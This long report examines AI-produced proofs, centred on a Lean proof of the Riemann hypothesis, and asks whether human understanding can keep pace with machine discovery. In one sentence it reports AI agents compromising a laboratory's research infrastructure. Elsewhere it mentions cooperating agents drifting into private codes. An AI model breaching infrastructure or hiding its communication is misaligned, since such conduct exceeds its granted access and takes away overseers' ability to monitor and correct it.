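People still had to judge the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes up one line of Mathlib. In words, every complex number *s* where the zeta function is zero has real part ½, provided that *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests what each condition does by removing it. Without the condition on even numbers, −2 would be a counterexample. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives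 about −0.977 there. David Loeffler's first formal version left out the condition that *s* is not 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unconnected with primes.

Specialists had examined that line long before November. Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

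On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and people could read it, but it did not prove the hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. De Toffoli and Duede think an intelligible argument that fails to establish its result is at least as serious a problem as a correct proof that nobody understands.

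### What people could explain by early December

At first people could explain very little of the proof. The outline in Alpöge's note made no sense to experts, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. One expert told the magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take the note seriously. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) gives Terence Tao's first impression, which was that the proof uses the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a large web of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. A few days after the release, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

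Rubinstein's guide to the proof shows how far an explanation had got by 22 November. He wrote its 265 pages with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. He derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but proves none of them outright, and he indicates what he takes from the Lean code. A reader can therefore learn which conditions imply the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet why those conditions hold.

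McBurnett lists more explanatory material that appeared before the end of the month: a 45-page outline by Rubinstein, a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola in which he marks the steps he accepts without checking, and an interactive atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki with links to individual lines of Lean. Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, extended the method to the zeta functions of whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. Applying an idea to a new problem is usually a sign of understanding it, but this extension came before anyone had fully explained the original.

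A second atlas, Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, gives a rough idea of why the proof is hard to follow. It sorts the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields. When one of its steps used another, the two belonged to different fields 29 per cent of the time, also the highest share of the five. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically from file names and the names of results, so the figures are approximate. But they fit the view of the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who, Torres reports, thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

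People can still understand a proof this broad. Specialists in a dozen fields could each explain a part, as they could with an ordinary vaccine. But somebody has to find where the parts begin and end, and specialists on both sides of a connection need to be able to question it. When people write a proof across several fields, they work out these connections as they go, whereas Alpöge and Claude produced them first, in code.

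Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari rejected this in Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Borrowing an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book in an enormous library and taken it off the shelf. He wrote that "the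 work on RH can begin" now that everyone can try to read it.

Tao had proposed a stricter rule in August. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. The rule concerns what journals should accept as finished mathematics, not whether the theorem is true. Calegari's case for releasing the code is compatible with this rule, since nobody can start to explain a proof that stays on a company's servers.

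The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, also distinguishes correctness from understanding. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and describes the road from there to "rigorous human understanding" as arduous. The institute wrote its prize rules when formal checking was much less developed, but it stands by their principles, which it says concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It did not award the prize in the update, and it defended the unhurried pace of its evaluation.

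Two weeks is too short to judge whether people will understand the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. What was known by early December shows that a proof can be verified within a day when the work of explaining it has barely begun, even for the most famous problem in mathematics.

### A shorter proof and the time it takes to read

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. By the next day Rubinstein had checked the compact edition with six kernels, and all accepted it.

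At one line a minute, the original 17 million lines would take about 142 working years of 2,000 hours each to read. The readable edition would take two and a half working years, and the compact edition about 32 forty-hour weeks. In five days, the proof went from too long for anyone to read in a lifetime to short enough for a determined person to read in a year.

Rubinstein describes the new version as a rewriting of the original. This was much easier than discovering a proof, because Sernau's group knew the theorem was true, already had a complete proof, and could use Lean to test any shorter passage as soon as they had it. The original could also be cut heavily, since the new version has less than half of one per cent as many lines. AI-written Lean code is often a poor draft. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the company Math,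 Inc. produced AI-written code for a theorem about packing spheres, the team already working on that theorem found it easier to throw the code away and start again than to clean it up.

Shortening a proof this way doesn't require anyone to understand it, because Lean can confirm that a cut is valid without knowing what the passage was for. Line counts are a poor measure of understanding for other reasons too. The compact edition of the Riemann proof has a quarter as many lines as the readable one, yet Sernau's group evidently expected people to follow the longer one more easily. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but mathematicians have understood Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s and can explain its strategy in a lecture. A reader who went through every line of the Riemann proof would be repeating the kernel's work. To understand the proof, they would need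 to find the few ideas that make most of the lines predictable, as the factorisation of *n*³ − *n* does for the six separate sums.

The shorter version still matters because mathematicians can look for those ideas in 794 files instead of 175,187. Something similar had happened with an earlier result about the zeta function. Claude had shown that more than 67.25 per cent of the zeros covered by the hypothesis lie where Riemann expected, and Alpöge and Ralph Furman had verified the proof. Three weeks after Claude's result, a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn was about a new proof that was shorter and conceptually simpler. The announcement for the talk called Claude's argument intricate and its main mechanism "not transparent".

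### Where proofs pile up

Tao describes a proof's path from discovery to standard theory as a pipeline with five stages. He arrives at them by asking what would go wrong if mathematicians simply tried to solve as many problems as possible. Many of their solutions would be wrong, so after generating proofs they have to verify them. They would then have correct proofs that nobody could explain, so somebody has to write a clear exposition. Even a clear proof can go unread, so other mathematicians have to accept it and build it into their own work. Finally, the important results have to enter the standard theory of the field, where textbook writers replace the first proof with the right one and connect it to related results. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable.

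Institutions such as journals and prizes developed when proofs were scarce. Tao expects that when proofs are abundant, they will accumulate at every stage after discovery. Correct proofs will wait for someone to write a readable account, readable ones will overwhelm the volunteer experts who referee papers, and published ones will be too numerous for anyone to work into a standard theory. Verification can also fall behind. By August, a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to check. Some submitters said they were not qualified to check their proofs either.

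OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If a specialist needed two weeks to read and judge each manuscript, all 722 would take about 29 working years, not including any time spent rewriting them.

Lean removed only part of that burden. Buzzard counted 290 results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more. The company also withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Avigad and colleagues found astonishing and important mathematics in the release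 but judged most of the written proofs impenetrable. OpenAI promised to improve the writing in future releases and to fund workshops on understanding major AI results.

AI systems can write acceptable proofs under some conditions. Tao cites the second round of First Proof, a test in which mathematicians supplied ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online. Experts refereed the answers from four AI systems for correctness and exposition. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. A specialist had already solved each of these problems, so somebody already knew what a good explanation would look like.

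Mathematicians had faced a situation like the Riemann case earlier, with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, with its speed growing without limit. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, at least when an outside force pushes the fluid. The company released a Lean proof and a manuscript. A few weeks later Avigad and colleagues wrote that there seemed to be little doubt about the result, although the manuscript was "mostly incomprehensible". Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Someone who worked through the manuscript would therefore not be reading the argument that Lean had checked.

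Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, and he did not expect an answer to change weather forecasting. Mathematicians wanted a solution mainly for the new methods it might require. De Toffoli and Duede similarly call OpenAI's result an answer but not yet a solution.

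Other work on fluids that year went better because people stayed involved in the writing. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove breakdown for several fluid equations with an outside force, and spent weeks reworking the arguments before releasing them in September. Buckmaster explained the key ideas to Tao by phone, and Tao (2026) summarised the strategy in a few sentences. The proof builds a flow by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples. The slower parts of the flow amplify each new set of ripples exponentially, until the ripples dominate and the next round can begin. The ripples barely affect the slower parts, which keeps the construction under control.

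By 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao could rank three new results by how well people had digested them. The first was a readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that an ideal, frictionless fluid can break down with no outside force. The second was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations. Its strategy was clear, but the paper still needed rewriting. The Riemann proof was last. All three results involved heavy use of AI and had Lean proofs, so neither AI nor formal proof can explain why people understood some better than others.

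### AI results that people came to understand

Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture required the least work from readers. It is an explicit map in three dimensions that people can check quickly and reuse without knowing where it came from. Adding a fourth coordinate that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in four dimensions, and adding more coordinates in the same way gives one in every higher dimension. Weinreich (2026) reports in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week.

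Understanding why such a map exists is harder, and that was the aim of Tao's *digestion*. Weinreich, who opposes the use of AI in mathematics, objects that Tao's account reported ideas he got from AI while writing it. In Weinreich's view, mathematicians who only pass on explanations are messengers, and writing a proof builds an understanding that reading one cannot. Tao's disclosure that he used AI does not show how well he understood the result, because a person who can defend an explanation under questioning and extend it understands the result, wherever the explanation came from. Weinreich's worry about people who never write their own proofs is harder to dismiss, because they may lose the ability to do that questioning.

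The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. No single arrangement could refute this, so an internal OpenAI model had to construct arrangements of more and more points in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n*¹⁺ᶜ, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Avigad and colleagues count the result among the few from the big laboratories that added to understanding, and mathematicians have since built on it.

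In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials in many variables, where each variable is 0 or 1. If such a polynomial always lies between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. When a quantum computer reads only a little of its input, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer by reading the most influential variable first, then the next, and so on, so on most random inputs it doesn't need exponentially more reads. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone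 through and understood it.

These results had several advantages over the Riemann proof. The Jacobian counterexample is small enough for people to examine directly. The unit distance proof used existing mathematics, and a group of nine people could check it. Experts on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture already knew what would follow from the result, so its use was obvious. The Riemann proof also uses existing mathematics, but so much of it that readers first have to work out which specialists they need.

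Experts also gave all three results a great deal of attention, and that advantage is the hardest to extend to other proofs. If every manuscript in OpenAI's October release needed nine outside readers, as many as the unit distance proof had, journals would have to arrange 6,498 readings. The same specialists would also be needed for the Riemann proof.

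## Whether some discoveries are beyond human understanding in principle

Specialists may eventually work through the Riemann proof and the manuscripts in OpenAI's release. Some writers think that other discoveries will stay opaque however long people study them. That could mean that a discovery has no short explanation, that it has one nobody has found yet, or that it has one that uses concepts people do not have.

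If a finding has no short explanation, looking for one wastes effort, and people would do better to test the finding thoroughly and limit what they use it for. If a short explanation exists but nobody has found it yet, it makes sense to keep looking, perhaps with the help of AI. If the explanation uses unfamiliar concepts, somebody has to learn them and teach them, as physics students learn what a field is. A specialist who is stuck on a verified result usually can't tell which of these situations applies.

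### Strings that no program can shorten

Mathematicians can define exactly what it means for something to have no short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The first million binary digits of π look random, but they also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

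Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and a counting argument shows why. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. To shorten one of them by more than *c* bits, a program must have fewer than *n* − *c* bits. The number of such programs is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1.

Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one *n*-bit string in 2ᶜ can be shortened by more than *c* bits. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. This holds for strings of any length and for every method of compression.

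Nearly all long strings are incompressible, but the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that nobody can prove this of a particular string above a certain level of complexity. Suppose a program searched through all the proofs in some formal system until it found one showing that a particular string has complexity above a billion bits, and then printed that string. The program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string would have a short description, contradicting the proof. A sound system therefore contains no such proof. As a result, a scientist who has failed to find a short description generally can't show that none exists.

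A short program is not necessarily an explanation, either. For example, a program could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proves the Riemann hypothesis. It needs little more than Lean's checking rules and the statement of the hypothesis, so the proof it finds has low Kolmogorov complexity, however long it is. But the search could outlast the universe, and reading the program would teach nobody anything about primes. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for how long a program takes to run, and it matters less to someone trying to follow a proof than the proof's length does.

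### Short theorems with very long proofs

In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a theorem with a short statement can have an enormously long proof in one formal system and a short proof in a stronger one. His method works in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One such theorem is "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.

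If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true. If it had a proof that short, Peano arithmetic could also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts the sentence. Peano arithmetic can still prove the sentence by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols to confirm that none is a proof of it, but this takes more than a googolplex symbols. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument for the sentence's truth becomes a short formal proof in the stronger system.

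The gap in proof length can be arbitrarily large. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of length *k* in the stronger system but no proof shorter than *f*(*k*) in the weaker one.

The logician Harvey Friedman found examples that are more natural than a sentence about its own proofs. One concerns trees, which are branching diagrams of points and lines. In any long enough sequence of trees where the *k*th tree has at most *k* + 10 points, some tree fits inside a later one. The shortest proof of this in Peano arithmetic has length at least *A*(1000), where *A*(0) = 1 and each later term is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The sequence starts 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next term has almost 20,000 digits. The proof is short in a system that also has axioms about sets of numbers.

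A mathematician who used only Peano arithmetic would be right that the tree theorem has no short proof there, but a colleague with stronger axioms could explain it in a lecture. A theorem that seems to have no short explanation may therefore need an additional idea. No single set of axioms solves the problem permanently, because every consistent system of this kind has its own short theorems with unmanageably long proofs.

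But these extreme cases have little direct bearing on AI. No computer can write out a googolplex symbols, so an AI system confined to Peano arithmetic could not produce the long proofs either. The handover argument concerns theorems whose shortest proofs are short enough for a machine to write but too long for people to follow, perhaps between a million and a trillion lines. Gödel's result does not show how many interesting theorems fall in that range.

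### Predictions as compressed data

The counting argument is about typical strings, and scientific data are not typical. Suppose a model predicts a million yes-or-no outcomes and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 each time. A standard coding method can use those probabilities to record each outcome in about −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15, bits. The whole record then takes about 152,000 bits instead of a million, plus the space to store the model. If the model takes 100,000 bits, the saving is about 748,000 bits, and fewer than one random string in 2⁷⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ could be shortened that much. Data that a model can predict this well must contain a pattern. We therefore can't conclude that most scientific findings are incompressible just because most strings are.

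But the compressed version may be just as hard to read. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained to predict orbits was a sort of compression, with about 180 units of training data for each parameter. Reading its 109 million parameters at one per second would take almost three and a half years, and the reader would learn nothing about gravity.

Shalyt and colleagues judge a theory by whether it compresses more phenomena into a simpler and more powerful mathematical structure. By that standard, Newton's short law for orbits does far better than the network, but cell biology may have no such law. Evolution has produced so many molecules with specific functions that even the shortest accurate model of a cell might need millions of numbers.

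A short formula isn't always enough for understanding. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram describes running a program that finds formulas for data. Given data on planetary orbits, it found a power of 0.7, close to the ⅔ in Kepler's third law. It also finds formulas for the prime numbers and for the relation between countries' populations and economic output. Wolfram says it is usually difficult to conclude much from such a formula unless people can connect it with things they already know.

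### Computations without a shortcut

Wolfram thinks that many questions have no short answer because of what he calls computational irreducibility. His favourite example is rule 30, a procedure for colouring rows of cells black or white. A new cell is black if either the cell to its upper left is black or at least one of the cells directly above and to its upper right is black, but not both. Starting from a single black cell, this simple rule produces a pattern that looks largely random. Wolfram argues in the essay *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* that if rule 30 performs a computation as sophisticated as those in a human brain, nobody can "outrun" it, and the only way to find out what it will do is to trace every step.

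The limit applies to AI too. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a similar system whose behaviour was partly simple and partly complex. The network continued the simple patterns correctly but got the complex ones only roughly right. If a process is irreducible, a fast computer can reach the result sooner than a person can, but it can't provide a shorter explanation. Wolfram thinks science is possible because irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that someone can work out with limited effort. He expects AI to help find some of them.

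Wolfram's general principle that such systems are all equally sophisticated is only a hypothesis, and failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. AlphaFold, for example, usually predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence without tracing the movements of the folding chain. Simulating every movement takes an enormous amount of computing, and before AlphaFold a biologist might reasonably have concluded that there was no other way to find the shape.

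Irreducibility also allows a limited kind of understanding. Anyone who knows rule 30 can explain why a given cell is black by pointing to the three cells above it, and can say which changes to those cells would have made it white. But they can't summarise why a cell a million rows down is black.

### Concepts that people lack

Wolfram thinks human mathematics may lack the concepts needed to explain some machine-generated proofs in a way people can follow. Such a proof may be easy to check but contain no familiar theorems to orient the reader. In 2000 he searched systematically through possible axioms for logic and found a single axiom, with six operations, from which the rest of logic follows. The simplest system known before had nine. He confirmed the result with automated theorem proving, and says he could never have constructed the axiom himself. According to Wolfram Science's *Implications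 for the Future of Mathematics*, mathematicians can sample only "tiny slices" of what is possible.

Wolfram suggests that an AI system might know enough about people to propose a manageable series of concepts that they have not learned yet. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued for a more permanent barrier in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A rat cannot grasp some things that a monkey can, and a monkey cannot grasp some things that people can. McGinn saw no reason why human minds should not also be closed to some properties.

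McGinn's main example of something humans cannot understand was whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People know their own consciousness through introspection and study the brain through the senses, but neither method shows them both. McGinn argued that theorising from sensory evidence would only produce more physical concepts, so people would never reach the property that connects the brain to consciousness. He thought the property was perfectly natural and that a different sort of mind might find it obvious.

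The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey can't understand the questions of physics, so it isn't baffled by them, whereas people can ask the questions that McGinn thinks they can't answer. People have also reached concepts far removed from anything they can perceive, often by way of familiar ones. Shalyt and colleagues mention that James Clerk Maxwell first developed his theory of electromagnetism using imaginary mechanical vortices. Physicists later discarded the vortices but kept the equations.

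McGinn's argument is especially hard to apply to formal proofs. Any new concept in a Lean proof needs a definition in terms of earlier ones, so a reader can trace it back to ideas that mathematicians already have. The chain may be too long to hold in mind, but a better definition could shorten it.

The physicist David Deutsch disagrees with McGinn, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough memory and time. Deutsch holds that brains are universal in this sense and that thinking is a form of computation. If so, an alien or an AI system could be faster than a person or have a larger memory, but people could make up the difference with technology. He thinks the claim that only a superior mind could explain certain facts is little better than an appeal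 to the supernatural.

The weak point is the step from running a program to understanding what it does. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Similarly, someone could apply the rules of Lean's kernel to every line of the Riemann proof and have no idea why the theorem is true. Deutsch could reply that understanding means creating explanations, and that people can do this for any subject, but that ability is what is in dispute, and the universality of computers doesn't prove it. Even if Deutsch is right, he has shown only that no discovery is permanently closed to people. The handover argument is about how quickly people can reach explanations, and one that took a thousand years would not help anyone now.

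In Chiang's story for *Nature*, later retitled *The Evolution of Human Science* (Black Gate, *Birthday Reviews*), ordinary brains cannot use the metahumans' neural link. A compatible brain requires gene therapy before the embryo's nerve cells start to form, so no adult scientist can ever acquire one. Human scientists still make some progress by deciphering a set of metahuman papers that are ten years old, on the genetics of tissue compatibility, and experiments confirm that they have read them correctly.

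Critics in the story compare the human researchers' work to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were already available. The fictional editorial replies that humans are not competing with metahumans and may notice uses the metahumans have overlooked, such as a therapy that would gradually raise an ordinary mind to the metahuman level. It ends by noting that the people who invented the technology behind metahumans "were no smarter than we". This offers limited reassurance, because people can build something without being able to follow what it later does, and engineers who train neural networks are already in that position.

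### The human window

The British AI researcher Donald Michie treated the problem as one of design. *The Creative Computer* (1984), which he wrote with Rory Johnston, describes a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977 for endings with a king and queen against a king and rook. Thompson had calculated the best move in each of about four million positions and stored the results in a table. The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, but two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly tried to do so against the program and failed. The program kept moving its rook away from its king, which chess players learn never to do. The masters wanted a strategy that explained these moves, but neither Thompson nor the program could give them one.

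The table gives too little information, because each entry contains a move but no reason for it. A program that works out every line of play from the rules can show all its reasoning, but nobody can take in a tree of a million positions. Michie used the term "human window" for the narrow band between these extremes, where the amounts of calculation and memory both suit a person.

van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe the window as an overlap. People can carry out the table's instructions without understanding them, and can understand the full search without being able to carry it out. Two designs in between allow both. One has rules that match types of position to moves. The other has rules that match types of position to intermediate goals, and then searches a few moves ahead for a way to reach the goal. Michie wanted researchers to find out whether each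 task has such a window and, if so, to build their programs inside it. He later proposed judging learning programs partly by whether they could teach people what they had learned.

Michie anticipated the objection, which he called "technomorphic", that computers and brains have different strengths, so a program should use whatever method suits the computer rather than copy human limitations. He replied that efficiency is not the only thing that matters, and that some loss of performance is acceptable because computers keep getting cheaper and people do not. He cited a Dutch steel mill whose output fell after the company installed advanced automation in 1975. The operators did not fully understand the control programs, so they stood back and intervened too late.

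A more serious difficulty is that some tasks may have no human window. Michie could compare several designs for a small chess ending, but nobody chooses how a neural network stores what it learns during training. If every program that performs a task well is too complicated to understand, making one understandable could mean making it perform worse.

But Michie underestimated how far people can adapt when he wrote that their mental structures "cannot be changed". The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed at first to beat Thompson's table within the fifty moves allowed, but after studying the ending he won a rematch on the fiftieth move. Chess grandmasters have since learned new concepts from a neural network. Learning can extend the range of what people understand, although nobody knows how far.

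### What the known AI results illustrate

In the clearest examples from AI, an explanation existed but nobody had found it yet. Scientists used ordinary laboratory methods to work out how abaucin kills bacteria. Within three weeks, a simpler argument replaced Claude's intricate one about the zeros of the zeta function. The Riemann proof shrank so much in five days that its original length was clearly a poor guide to how short a proof could be. It is still unclear whether anyone will find a proof that fits in a lecture. These examples are also skewed towards discoveries that people can explain, because people can be sure that a short explanation exists only after they have found one.

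AI has produced some mild examples of concepts that people lacked. Krenn's group had not thought of a photon's crystal of origin as something to entangle until a program produced a design that relied on it, but the idea took only days to learn. No known AI result depends on a concept that people have studied at length and been unable to grasp. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that future AI systems may use mathematics they can share with each other but not explain to people. They note that cooperating AI agents sometimes drift from ordinary language into their own codes. But an unfamiliar code can express familiar ideas, so this is weak evidence for concepts that humans cannot understand.

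No known AI result clearly illustrates the claim that some discoveries have no short explanation. The four-colour theorem is a better candidate, though people designed the strategy for its proof. Mathematicians reworked the proof in the 1990s and reduced the number of configurations to 633, but they still needed a computer to check them. This suggests there may be no short proof, but it does not rule out one that uses a different approach.

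AlphaFold's predictions could belong in any of the three groups. There may be a short theory of how a protein's sequence determines its shape, perhaps in terms biologists have not thought of, or the shape may depend on too many details for any short theory to capture. Finding such a theory would settle the question, but one could still exist even if decades of searching failed to find it.

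## How reliance on unexplained findings grows and skills decline

Even when a short explanation of a result exists, finding it may take years. People have to decide whether to use the result in the meantime, and according to the handover argument, they usually will.

### The pressure to use what works

Suppose two companies use AI to find battery materials, with each new material building on the last. Both test every material for a year. The first company then sells it and moves on, while the second spends another year working out why the material works before moving on. If each material stores 20 per cent more energy than the one before, after six years the first company's batteries store almost three times as much energy as they did at the start, and the second company's about 1.7 times as much.

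Waiting can help the second company. It would keep up with its rival if understanding each material helped it improve the next one by 44 per cent instead of 20. Krenn's group gained a similar benefit from the link between quantum experiments and graph theory, which let physicists answer many new questions at once. The second company would also benefit if its rival's batteries started failing for reasons nobody could find. But it can't count on either, and it loses sales immediately.

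Governments face similar pressure. Jeannot describes the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025, as a geopolitical decision more than a scientific one, and argues that competition with China drives its timetable. The programme is meant to double scientific productivity within ten years, with AI agents proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Hardware adds to the pressure because it goes out of date in three to five years, and its owners want to use it intensively before then. Training a researcher brings results much more slowly, although someone trained in their twenties may still be productive thirty years later.

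Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions a similar call for coordination from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both were talking about the dangers of advanced AI, and only indirectly about unexplained findings. Still, a company that could slow down alone without losing anything would have less reason to ask its competitors to join.

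Companies sometimes pause or restrict research on their own. In July 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. The following month it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models then fell by 59 per cent in a week, but that increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. So the restriction moved much of the research to other models. A rule that made laboratories wait for explanations of findings in one area might similarly move research to other areas.

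A voluntary rule among scientists would be hard to enforce. Heidari and Mohseni point out that nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking an AI system for one, so a rule against using the better tool in private would mostly depend on goodwill.

This is better evidence of pressure to use AI than of pressure to use findings nobody understands, because a chemist can use AI every day and still understand every result. But people do build on unexplained results when they can, as Axiom did with the Riemann proof.

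### When findings outgrow explanations

A simple illustrative model shows how quickly a gap can open between what a field has verified and what people can explain. Suppose a field verifies 100 findings in the first year and twice as many each year after that. After five years it has 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 + 1,600 = 3,100 findings. If people can explain 100 findings a year, that covers 500 of them, or 16 per cent. If the number they can explain starts at 100 and grows by half each year, it covers about 1,319, or 43 per cent. If that number also doubles each year, it covers them all.

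| Yearly growth in explanations | Share understood after 5 years | Share understood after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 1% |
| 50% | 43% | 11% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whether explanation keeps up with discovery depends on the ratio of their growth rates. A field might start with no backlog and just enough capacity to explain its first year's findings. If the number of new findings then multiplies by *g* each year and the capacity to explain them by *a*, where *a* is no larger than *g*, capacity in year *n* equals (*a*/*g*)ⁿ⁻¹ of that year's findings. If findings double each year and capacity grows by 50 per cent (*g* = 2, *a* = 1.5), this fraction is three quarters in the second year, 32 per cent in the fifth and under 8 per cent in the tenth.

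People can understand more findings than before while understanding a smaller share of the ones they use. In the same example, they explain five times as many findings in the fifth year as in the first.

The model also treats all findings as equally important. Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to start with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, and those that many other findings depend on. Suppose these make up a tenth of the total and people can explain 100 findings a year. If people always explain the important findings first, they understand 81 per cent of them after five years. After ten years they understand only 7 per cent, because important findings alone now arrive far faster than 100 a year. Explaining the important findings first delays the decline in understanding, but can't prevent it if the number of findings always grows faster than the number people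 can explain.

Loss of skill widens the gap between findings and explanations. If people can explain 100 findings in the first year and 10 per cent fewer each year after that, they will never explain more than 1,000 in total. AI could offset the loss by making each remaining expert more productive. If productivity grows by half each year while the number of experts falls by 10 per cent, the number of findings explained each year still grows by 35 per cent. After five years, people would understand 32 per cent of the findings, compared with 43 per cent if the number of experts had stayed the same.

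The outcome therefore depends on whether AI speeds up explanation as much as discovery. AI clearly speeds up explanation to some degree, as Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof showed. Ordinary scientists also use AI to absorb other people's work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

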